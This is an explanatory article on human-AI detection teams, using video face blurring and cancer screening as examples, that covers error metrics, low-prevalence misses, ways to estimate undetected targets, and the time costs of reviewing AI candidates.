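# Human-AI Teams in Detection Tasks: When to Let the AI Search and the Human Check

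## Detection tasks, their two kinds of error, and what counts as a better team

A detection task is a search for every instance of something in a large body of material. Radiologists search scans for tumours, programmers search code for bugs, and people who publish video search it for faces they have to blur. An AI system can now search the material first and propose places to look. A person then reviews the proposals and takes responsibility for the result. Researchers call the pair a human-AI team. How well the team does depends on both how many mistakes the AI makes and what kind they are, because people can repair some kinds far more easily than others.

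Face blurring shows the problem well. An annotator draws a box round each face in each frame of a video, and software blurs whatever is inside the box. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied professional annotators doing this on thirty-second clips of 900 frames each in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*. They point out that a face left unblurred in a single frame can reveal who the person is for the entire video, even if the annotator boxed it correctly in the other 899 frames.

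Each face in each frame is a target, meaning a thing the reviewer should find, and each box the AI proposes is a candidate. There are two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is a target that nobody flagged or marked. A false alarm (false positive) is a candidate with no target behind it, such as a box around a pattern on a cushion. The reviewer can catch a false alarm by checking one box, but she has to search all of every frame to catch a miss, because nothing on the screen shows where it is.

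A team's score also depends on what counts as a single target. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) shows a medical scan on which an algorithm finds nearly all the diseased voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) but misses whole lesions. This can happen because a small lesion contains few voxels. The same problem arises in video. An annotator who covers a person's face in 891 of 900 frames scores 99% if each box counts as a target, but zero if the targets are people whose identity is protected, because the face is still visible in nine frames.

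### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of all targets that were found, and precision is the share of flagged or marked items that are targets:

recall = found / (found + misses)

precision = found / (found + false alarms)

It is easy to push either one up at the expense of the other. An AI that boxed every patch of every frame would have perfect recall and be useless. An AI that flagged only the one clearest face in the video would probably have perfect precision, and would be useless too. People who compare detectors therefore often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

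F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × found / (2 × found + misses + false alarms)

A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two ingredients, so one excellent number cannot make up for a terrible one.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor measure when targets are rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 but raises 495 false alarms is right 94.9% of the time, so it scores lower on accuracy than the rule that finds nothing. Accuracy is also hard to define for video, because there is no clear way to count the boxes an annotator was right not to draw. F1 avoids this problem because its formula does not include correct rejections.

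### Two AIs with the same F1

Suppose a video contains 100 targets, and two AIs produce the following.

| | Found | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 83 | 17 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| AI B | 98 | 2 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The two AIs have nearly the same F1 (0.897 for AI A and 0.899 for AI B). In the second form of the formula, F1 depends only on the ratio of errors to targets found, and misses and false alarms count equally as errors. AI A makes 19 errors for 83 finds, about the same rate as AI B's 22 for 98. But if someone published the video with no further checks, AI A would leave 17 faces unblurred, while AI B would leave two and blur 20 pieces of furniture.

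AI A is a high-precision AI, which flags an item only when its confidence is high. AI B is a high-recall AI, which flags items readily but raises more false alarms. Xu and colleagues call the first kind "restrained" and the second "zealous".

Nothing forces anyone to weigh the two errors equally. A more general score, F-beta, multiplies the misses by β²:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × found / ((1 + β²) × found + β² × misses + false alarms)

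AI B scores higher than AI A with β = 2 (0.95 to 0.86), but lower with β = 0.5 (0.86 to 0.94). We can also weight the errors directly. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 17c + 2 for AI A's raw output and 2c + 20 for AI B's, so AI B is better when c exceeds 1.2. For face blurring, c is surely much higher than that.

An A and a B can come out of the same model. A detector gives each candidate a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score above which the AI shows the candidate to the reviewer. A lower threshold lets more candidates through, real and false alike. Xu and colleagues built both of their AIs on one face detector. For the zealous AI they kept every detection with a score of at least 0.01, and for the restrained one only those with at least 0.8. (The two AIs also used different software to link boxes from frame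 to frame, so the threshold was not the only difference.)

Tuning the threshold for the best F1 can be a mistake when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test set of 2,000 cases, a tenth of them positive, and set the cost of a miss at 20 times that of a false alarm. They compared five rules for setting the threshold. The rule that gave the highest F1, 0.74, also gave the highest cost, 473.5 units per 1,000 cases. A much lower threshold gave an F1 of only 0.52 but reduced the cost to 274 units per 1,000 cases.

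### What changes when targets are rare

The tie between AI A and AI B is also a fact about one particular video. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, for instance the share of frames with a face in them. As long as the faces themselves are no harder to see, recall does not depend on prevalence. Neither does the false-alarm rate, which is the share of target-free items that the AI flags. Precision does:

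precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Baygin and colleagues calculate that, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, precision falls from 0.889 when half the items are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data. Their detector scanned stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and official release dates showed which detections were real. When every date had an announcement, no detections were false. On a set of first Fridays, 82% of which had an announcement, 9% of detections were false. On a broad pool of business days, about a tenth of which had an announcement, 82% of detections were false. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% for the third, where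 precision was actually 18.3%.

The same arithmetic distinguishes the two face detectors. If the 100 faces were spread through ten times as much empty footage and false alarms grew in proportion, AI A would have 20 false alarms and AI B would have 200. Both would find as many faces as before, but AI A's F1 would fall to 0.82 and AI B's to 0.49, and someone would have to look at AI B's 200 false alarms. This is the most obvious objection to high-recall AI.

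### What the reviewer does

The reviewer can accept, reject or correct the AI's work. She accepts a box that is right, which in the tool Xu and colleagues used means leaving it alone. She rejects a false alarm by deleting it. She corrects (Xu and colleagues call this "solve") by repairing a bad box or drawing a new one around a face the AI missed.

If all the boxes on real faces are well placed, a perfect reviewer accepts 83 of AI A's candidates, rejects 2 and draws 17 new boxes. With AI B, she accepts 98, rejects 20 and draws 2. Drawing the new boxes is the hard part in both cases, because she doesn't know where the missing faces are or how many there are.

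### Two standards for a better team

A team can be better than the human working alone, or better than both the human and the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the first "human augmentation" and the second "human–AI synergy". The more common term for the second is complementarity.

A team can meet the first standard, augmentation, even when the person contributes nothing. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) notes that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by always following its advice. Suppose an annotator working alone finds 93 of the 100 faces. If she accepts every box from AI B without looking, recall rises to 98, which counts as augmentation.

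Still, the first standard is sometimes the right one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, and Xu and colleagues think face blurring is such a case. If nobody may publish the AI's output unchecked, a reviewer is needed even when the AI alone would have scored higher. But a higher score for the AI alone is still a concern, because it means the reviewer's changes do more harm than good on the measure used.

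Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define the stricter standard through losses. A loss is a number that measures how far a decision falls from the truth; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write L for the average loss over all the cases in a task. The team achieves complementarity when

L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) )

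The inequality is strict, so a tie with the better party does not count. The worked example has 25 cases. The AI alone gets 13 wrong and the human alone gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only 5 cases. A team that always picked the right party when there was one would therefore make 5 errors. The imagined team makes 9, which is fewer than 13, so it passes.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out one condition for a team to beat the AI and another for it to beat the human. If the team keeps the common answer whenever human and AI agree, it beats the AI exactly when it sides with the human against the AI more often rightly than wrongly. It beats the human exactly when it sides with the AI against the human more often rightly than wrongly. For an annotator who reviews boxes, the first condition means that her deletions and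 additions must fix more errors than they introduce. Campagner and colleagues found both conditions met in only three of seven clinical studies. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the average team beat the human but not the better of the two parties.

### Why the measure comes first

The definition leaves the choice of loss open. Hemmer and colleagues allow an error rate, precision, recall or a combination of measures. F1 is not an average over cases, but one can compute 1 − F1 for the whole video and compare that. The choice of loss can determine whether a team counts as better. Suppose the annotator now reviews AI B's boxes properly. She deletes 18 of the 20 false alarms but, working a little too fast, also deletes the boxes around three real faces.

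| | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 93 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AI B alone | 98 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Annotator with AI B | 95 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The team shows complementarity on F1 and precision, but its recall is lower than the AI's. It left five faces exposed, while the AI alone would have left two, and in this task one exposed face is enough to identify someone. Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing this table can choose whether to report that the team did better or worse than the AI.

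A team can never be faster than the AI alone, because the reviewer's hours are added to the AI's. Complementarity on time is therefore impossible, and it is more useful to compare the team's time with that of an annotator working alone. Time also has to be measured separately from F1, since Xu and colleagues had two teams that finished with almost identical F1 scores but differed in recall and in hours worked.

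Even with the right measure, complementarity shows only that a team does better than its human or its AI would alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that an unskilled human and an inaccurate AI can meet this standard while still performing badly together. If an annotator finds 40 faces in a video, an AI finds 50, and the team finds 55, the team is complementary but still misses too many faces for the video to be published. The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the effort it took, and it can be applied only afterwards, to material for which the right answers are known. Evaluating a face-blurring team therefore requires a minimum recall and a record of the hours worked, as well as a comparison with the human and the AI alone.

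With AI A, the person still has to search the whole video for 17 faces, whereas with AI B she mostly checks boxes that are already there and may stop looking for the last two faces. Xu and colleagues think the choice between such AIs depends on which error matters more and which one people can correct more easily. For face blurring, they argue, both considerations favour AI B. The same might not hold in a search for software bugs if every false report took an engineer an afternoon to check.

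## Measuring what people and the AI each miss

Whether a person can correct an AI's errors depends partly on what she misses. Suppose an annotator working alone misses 15 of 100 faces, and an AI working alone also misses 15. If they miss the same 15, the team will rarely find more than 85, however carefully she checks the AI's boxes. If they miss different faces, the team could in principle find all 100. Each has a recall of 85% in both cases, so their individual recall isn't enough to predict the team's.

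The first step is to have the human and the AI search the same material separately, then sort each one's errors by type. For faces, this means counting the misses separately for small faces, profiles, faces half behind a door and faces in the dark, and listing what sets off false alarms. The annotator has to search without seeing the AI's boxes, since the boxes can change what she misses.

### Why people miss targets

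People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment with an artificial baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

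Experts also miss more targets in their real work when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's ordinary work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about one case in a hundred had cancer. Six of the service's 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but greater effort in the laboratory seems an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients.

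People also seem more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. A person who seldom meets a target therefore behaves rather like a detector with a raised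 threshold, missing more targets and usually giving fewer false alarms.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and few workplaces give that feedback.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for much of the effect in most analyses, though Dewis and colleagues don't believe it accounts for all of it. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributed many of the misses to haste, because searchers caught them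 when they could correct their answers. Other attempts to reduce the effect have been less successful, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

Whatever the cause, a test in which half the items contain targets will probably overstate people's recall at work, so their recall has to be measured at close to the real prevalence.

Fading attention is a less reliable explanation for missed targets than is often assumed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their detection rate dropped after about half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the drop, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

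But people who set their own pace may not show the drop. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed readings of mammograms from more than a million women by 360 experts, who chose their own speed and breaks. The rate at which they found cancers did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and they also got faster. In earlier Norwegian data, the rate of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first hundred cases. Recording how long a reviewer has been working when she judges each item takes almost no effort, and those records are a better basis for a rule about breaks than the clock experiments.

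Finding one target can also make people miss another, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Sixty people found a hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% of the time when the same photograph also contained an easy one. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%.

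The sixty participants seem to have stopped looking too soon. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face there, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one. Participants who usually kept looking after finding one face also caught more of the hard faces. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) gave early stopping little weight and explained the misses mainly through attention, and these results are evidence against that view. Annotators may be more likely to miss a face in a crowded frame than in a frame with one face, so it makes sense to score the two separately.

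Some misses happen because the person never looked in the right place. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography lay in areas the radiologist hadn't searched. An AI that points to the place could help with these misses, but it may help less when the radiologist looked at the target and dismissed it.

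### What an AI misses

An AI doesn't get bored, and its threshold stays where someone set it. It misses targets for other reasons, some of which would surprise a human reviewer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with it than with text.

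Compounding would produce a drop of about that size, since four tries at 97% each will all succeed about 89% of the time. The effect is much larger in video, where a detector that boxed a face in 97% of 900 frames would leave it exposed in about 27 of them.

These percentages aren't miss rates for ordinary footage, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered wrong. The kinds of failure are more informative. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed first attempts at visual problems by cause. In 53% of them, the model misperceived something visible in the image, such as the direction an object faced. Another 41% were failures to infer something the image didn't show, and only 5% were failures of logic. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench*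 (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses across models.

So a second AI may be a poor check on the first, while a person might easily spot what both missed. But all three tests used general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. A dedicated face or cancer detector has its own blind spots, and only testing it on the kind of material it will search can reveal them.

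If an AI's answers vary from run to run, one remedy is to run it several times and keep everything that any run flagged. This raises recall, but each run also adds false alarms. Suppose there are 100 targets among 1,000 empty items. Each run has an 80% chance of finding each target and a 1% chance of flagging each empty item, and the runs are independent.

| Runs pooled | Targets found | False alarms | Precision | Targets found if the AI can never see 10 of them |
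|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 0.89 | 80 |
| 3 | 99 | 30 | 0.77 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 49 | 0.67 | 90 |

The last column also starts from 80 targets found per run, but this AI can never find ten of the 100 targets. Pooling runs recovers the targets it misses only some of the time, so the total levels off at 90 while false alarms keep accumulating. If the runs were fully independent, keeping only what at least two of three flagged would find about 90 targets and raise almost no false alarms. Real runs of one model share many errors, so the actual gain will be smaller. Many conventional detectors return identical boxes every time they process the same image, so repeating the run adds nothing unless someone first alters the image, for instance by enlarging it.

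### Estimating the misses nobody has seen

All of this assumes that someone knows where the targets are. The answer key usually comes from people who searched the material, and they miss targets too. There are several ways to estimate how many they missed.

One way to measure misses is to plant known targets. Evans and colleagues added known cancer cases to a clinic's workload, with fictitious names and records. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only if she tried to file an abnormal report on it. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Airport security similarly adds simulated weapons to X-ray images.

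If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faces, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 90%. If they also find 160 real faces, there are probably about 200 real ones in all. This calculation assumes that planted faces are as hard to find as real ones, which is easy to get wrong. A face pasted into a video may have a sharp edge that helps the annotator or the AI find it. Planted faces also have to be chosen from faces that somebody once found, so the hardest ones may be left out. Only a few faces should be planted, because more would raise the prevalence and make the reviewers more alert than usual. Planting is less promising as a way to reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen everything.

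Lawyers have a different method for checking large document searches, the elusion test. They take a random sample of the documents that the search discarded, read them, and count the relevant ones that eluded it:

estimated misses = items discarded × (targets in the sample / size of the sample)

Suppose a team has found 160 targets and discarded 10,000 items. A careful check of 500 of the discarded items, drawn at random, turns up 2 targets, or 0.4% of the sample. At that rate, the team missed about 40 targets among the 10,000 items, so its recall was about 160/200, or 80%.

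Two targets are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.44%, or 5 to 144 missed targets, which puts recall between 97% and 53%. A sample of 2,000 with 8 targets in it would give the same recall estimate of 80% but narrow the interval to roughly 67% to 90%. Even if the sample of 500 contained no targets, there could still be about 60 among the 10,000 (the one-sided 95% limit), and recall could be as low as 73%.

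The elusion test needs a truly random sample and a checker who recognises every target in it. The second requirement is hard to meet, because people tend to miss targets when they are as rare as two in 500 items. If the checker catches only 70% of the targets, as the radiologists did in the clinic, 2 finds imply about 57 missed targets, and the estimated recall drops to 74%. Having two people check separately would help. In video, it is better to divide the frames into small regions and sample the regions without boxes as the discarded items. Sampling only whole frames without boxes would overlook every missed face that shares a frame with a face somebody found.

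The last method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the two catches are two independent searches of the same material. Suppose the human finds 60 targets, the AI finds 90, and 50 of these are the same. The AI found 50 of the human's 60, which suggests a recall of 83%. If its 90 finds are 83% of everything, the total is 108:

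estimated total = human's finds × AI's finds / finds in common = 60 × 90 / 50 = 108

Together the human and the AI found 60 + 90 − 50 = 100 different targets, so an estimated 8 remain unseen. Before making this estimate, someone has to remove the false alarms and decide which finds are the same target. The human must also search without seeing the AI's boxes, because if she looks where the AI pointed, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks.

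The formula depends on the assumption that a target the human missed is no harder for the AI to find than one she found. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. If the video also contains 32 faces in shadow too deep for either to see, the counts are still 60, 90 and 50, and the formula still gives 108, but the true total is 140. The AI's recall is then 64%, rather than the estimated 83%.

The estimate can be too low even if no target is completely invisible. Suppose there are 100 easy faces and 100 hard ones, and the human and the AI each find 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones, or 100 in total. If chance alone decides which faces each finds, they will have about 64 easy faces and 4 hard ones in common. The formula then gives 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147 faces, which implies that both missed about 15 when they actually missed 68. The easy faces produce nearly all of the overlap,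 which makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

People who search the same picture twice tend to repeat their misses. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people looked twice at displays that each held an easier and a harder target. They missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Pairing two similar AI models would probably work even worse than having one person search twice, because models often fail for the same reason.

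A human and an AI are a better choice, but small, blurred and half-hidden faces are likely to be hard for both, so it is safer to treat 108 as a minimum than as a best guess. The estimate can also be too high if each is good at finding the faces the other misses, because few faces will then be found by both. Planted faces can show which error is occurring. Suppose the human misses 20 of 100 planted faces and the AI misses 10. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to miss about 2 of the same faces. If they miss the same 8, they tend to miss the same kinds of faces, and the capture-recapture estimate is too low.

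## Splitting review into accept, reject and correct, and timing each action

Deleting a false alarm and marking a missed face each fix one error, but marking the face can take ten times as long. A designer therefore can't estimate how many hours a team will need from counts of misses and false alarms alone. The estimate also requires separate timings for accepting, rejecting and correcting.

### What each action costs in tracked video

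The face-blurring tool links the boxes on one face across frames into a track with a single ID. Xu and colleagues calculated how many mouse clicks each action needs in a stretch of n frames.

| What the AI produced | What the annotator does | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A good track on a real face | Leaves it alone | 0 |
| A false track | Deletes its ID in any one frame | 2, whatever its length |
| Nothing, though a face is there | Draws a box and adjusts it through the frames | Up to n |
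| A bad track on a real face | Adjusts it frame by frame, or deletes it and starts again | n or more |

Boxing a missed face often takes far fewer than n clicks, because the tool fills in the frames between two boxes the annotator draws. She needs to draw only a few boxes if the face holds still, but many if it keeps turning. Counting clicks also leaves out the time she spends deciding. For example, before she deletes a track that starts on a cushion, she should check that it doesn't drift onto somebody's face later.

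Annotation time adds up quickly in video. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotators who outlined an object from scratch in every frame took 37.8 seconds per frame. At the six frames per second they worked with, a ten-second clip would take about 38 minutes. With the help of the paper's model, which outlines objects in video, they needed 4.5 seconds per frame. That would cut the clip to four and a half minutes, though one twice as long would still take about twice the time.

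Xu and colleagues recorded annotators' screens to see how they spent their time. In each of two pilot sessions, two weeks apart, ten annotators with above-average experience reviewed the AI's boxes on a 1,200-frame video of a busy shopping scene. They spent most of their effort on a small fraction of the candidates, mainly tiny boxes, clusters of duplicates, and tracks that lasted only a few frames.

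Xu and colleagues then designed their high-recall AI to produce fewer of these. It kept only the most confident box in each cluster and dropped every track shorter than ten consecutive frames. The second rule discarded some real faces, but annotators were much faster at annotating a face from scratch than at filling the gaps between scattered fragments of a track. So a poor candidate on a real target can take annotators more time than no candidate, provided they notice the target without it.

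The pilot sessions also tested whether it helped to tell annotators how confident the AI was, by labeling each box "Certain" or "Uncertain". The labels complicated the task and confused people, and Xu and colleagues left them out of the main experiment. Annotators had to look at every box anyway, so the labels probably added something to think about without saving any work.

### The simpler accept-or-solve model

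Confidence matters much more in an earlier model with only two actions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who receives a recommendation and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the problem herself. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving costs an extra λ in time and effort, and she gets a share a of the problems right when she solves them. If p is the AI's confidence, and it is a true estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

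value of accepting = p − (1 − p) × β

value of solving = a − (1 − a) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

If a person never makes a mistake when she solves (a = 1), and λ = 0.5 and β = 1, she should accept any recommendation with at least 75% confidence. If the penalty for a wrong decision (β) were 9 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 95%.

In this model, the AI's accuracy matters only on the cases the human will accept, so a team can do better with a less accurate AI. Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulations by training AIs to maximise the team's expected payoff. On one artificial dataset, this training lowered a simple AI's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which included credit and hospital records, the actual payoff fell, even though the expected payoff usually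 rose. The mathematics is sound, but these results give little reason to expect a gain in practice.

The model suits loan applications, where the AI makes a recommendation on every case, but it fits searches less well. In a search for faces, an annotator can delete a box around a cushion without redoing the AI's work, and the model doesn't include such a quick action. It also doesn't cover faces the AI misses, because there is no recommendation for the annotator to accept or overrule. Finally, it assumes that accepting a recommendation takes no effort. This is harmless when every case gets exactly one recommendation, but in a search, one AI may show many more candidates than another, and someone has to look at each of them.

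### Checking a box and drawing one

Researchers who needed large numbers of boxes to train object detectors timed these actions in the 2010s. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues showed five annotators boxes and asked whether each correctly marked an object of a given kind. A yes or no took 1.6 seconds on average, and about 2.2 seconds for borderline boxes. Drawing a box by the usual method took 26 seconds, or 42 with quality control.

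About 15% of the quick yes judgements and 9% of the quick no judgements were wrong, and nearly half of the errors involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture. A reviewer of small faces would probably need more than 1.6 seconds per box, or make more mistakes.

Annotators in the same study also tried naming what was wrong with each bad box, for instance that it covered only part of the object. This took 2.4 seconds per box. With this detail, the software found the object in fewer attempts, but the whole job took longer. Locating 81% of the objects took 7.7 hours, compared with 5.8 hours to locate 83% with plain yes-or-no answers.

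Drawing boxes soon became much faster. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, asked annotators to click on an object's top, bottom, left-most and right-most points instead of dragging out a rectangle. This took 7 seconds per box, and the boxes were as good as those drawn the old way. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports 7.4 seconds per box for the same method across a very large collection.

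The older figures also show a large gap between the median and the mean. The median time to draw one box was 25.5 seconds, and checking its quality took another 9. When the figures included boxes that failed the check and had to be redrawn, the median rose to 55 seconds, and the mean was 117. A designer budgeting hours needs the mean, because a few very slow boxes can take up much of the total time.

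If checking is quick and drawing is slow, even a doubtful candidate can be worth showing. Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, worked out when. Suppose an annotator knows that a picture contains a cat and has to produce a box around it. If she first checks a proposed box that has a chance p of being good enough, she always spends the checking time, and with probability 1 − p she has to draw a box as well:

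expected time = check time + (1 − p) × draw time

This is less than the time for drawing straight away when

p > check time / draw time

If checking a proposal takes 1.8 seconds and drawing takes 25.5, the proposal is worth checking when its chance of acceptance is above 7%. If drawing takes 7 seconds, the chance must be above 26%.

Konyushkova and colleagues ran simulations with the 7-second drawing time. With a strong detector and a loose standard for the box, checking one proposal before drawing reduced the average time to 2.5 seconds. With a weak detector and a strict standard, checking one proposal increased the average to 7.6 seconds, and checking every proposal before drawing increased it to 31.8 seconds.

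Their rule assumes the annotator knows the object is there. In a search, a candidate can also show her a target she would have overlooked, which is a reason to display it even when checking it saves no time.

Recent timings for boxes are in a similar range. Annotators in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) took about 4 seconds per box, plus a second to move to the next image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives averages of 6.3 to 11.6 seconds per box across several datasets, but its records don't distinguish between drawing, correcting and accepting a box. Figures like these can't show which action a better AI would make unnecessary.

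### When most candidates need repair

A short average review time usually means that people could accept most of the AI's work. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), reviewers checked 500 computer-drawn outlines (masks) of object parts that a robot might use. They accepted 76.6%, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%. Review took 4.5 seconds per mask, compared with about 90 seconds to make one from scratch. On 500 masks from scenes where several parts needed outlining, they accepted 65.4%, corrected 30.2% and rejected 4.4%, and review took 10.4 seconds per mask.

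Those times cover only the masks the software produced. In the second set, it found 78.2% of the valid regions, so roughly 130 to 140 had no mask. Drawing them at 90 seconds each would take more than three hours, while reviewing the 500 masks took less than an hour and a half.

Checking a machine's labels can save little time when people have to correct most of them. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labelled Brazilian television news with the kind of situation each word brings to mind and who or what takes part in it. When software based on a language model had labelled the text first, the annotators accepted only 6.6% of its work unchanged. They deleted 19.7%, revised 65.5% and added some labels of their own. The average time per sentence fell only from 14.96 to 12.97 minutes, and on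 seven of the 12 documents the annotators were no faster than people who started from scratch.

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) shows the effect of better candidates within a single project. Over nine rounds of correcting the output of a program that analyses the grammar of medieval Latin, the share of words that needed correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. Some of that gain may have come from practice.

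Other results with language models are mixed. Suggestions reduced the time to label opinions in a text from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds in *AnnoABSA* (2026). In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), they didn't speed up subjective labelling, but the people who received them also had to spend time rating each one. Most of the 18 video annotators in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) were faster with AI help, and they saved the most time when they could submit its work unedited. An AI's precision and recall won't predict these differences unless the scoring also counts how many of its correct finds need editing.

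### Adding up the time

These pieces fit into one formula for the reviewer's total time:

time = scanning
\+ accept time × true candidates
\+ reject time × false alarms
\+ repair time × bad candidates
\+ add time × AI misses the human finds

Scanning is the time the reviewer spends looking for targets the AI didn't flag. Here, a true candidate marks a real target and she can accept it as it is, while a bad candidate marks a real target but she needs to correct it.

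In the earlier example, AI A found 83 of 100 faces with 2 false alarms, and AI B found 98 with 20 false alarms. Suppose that accepting a box takes 1 second, rejecting one takes 3 seconds and adding a missed face takes 30 seconds. Suppose also that no boxes need repair and that the annotator finds 70% of the faces the AI missed. The table omits scanning time because it is the same with both AIs.

| | With AI A | With AI B |
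|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 83 × 1 = 83 s | 98 × 1 = 98 s |
| Rejecting | 2 × 3 = 6 s | 20 × 3 = 60 s |
| Adding | 11.9 × 30 = 357 s | 1.4 × 30 = 42 s |
| Total before scanning | 446 s | 200 s |
| Team recall | 95% | 99% |

AI B takes less than half the time and leaves fewer faces exposed. Its two misses may well be harder to spot than AI A's 17, so 70% could be too high. But even if the annotator found neither, the team's recall would be 98%.

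The result depends heavily on how long it takes to reject a flag and to add a missed target. If a rejection took more than about 17 seconds, review would be faster with AI A. This could happen when each flag points to a suspected software bug. If adding a target took 7 seconds, the figure for drawing a box on a still image, the totals would be 172 seconds with AI A and 168 with AI B. Most of AI B's time advantage therefore comes from how long it takes to follow a missed face through many frames, but AI B would still have higher recall.

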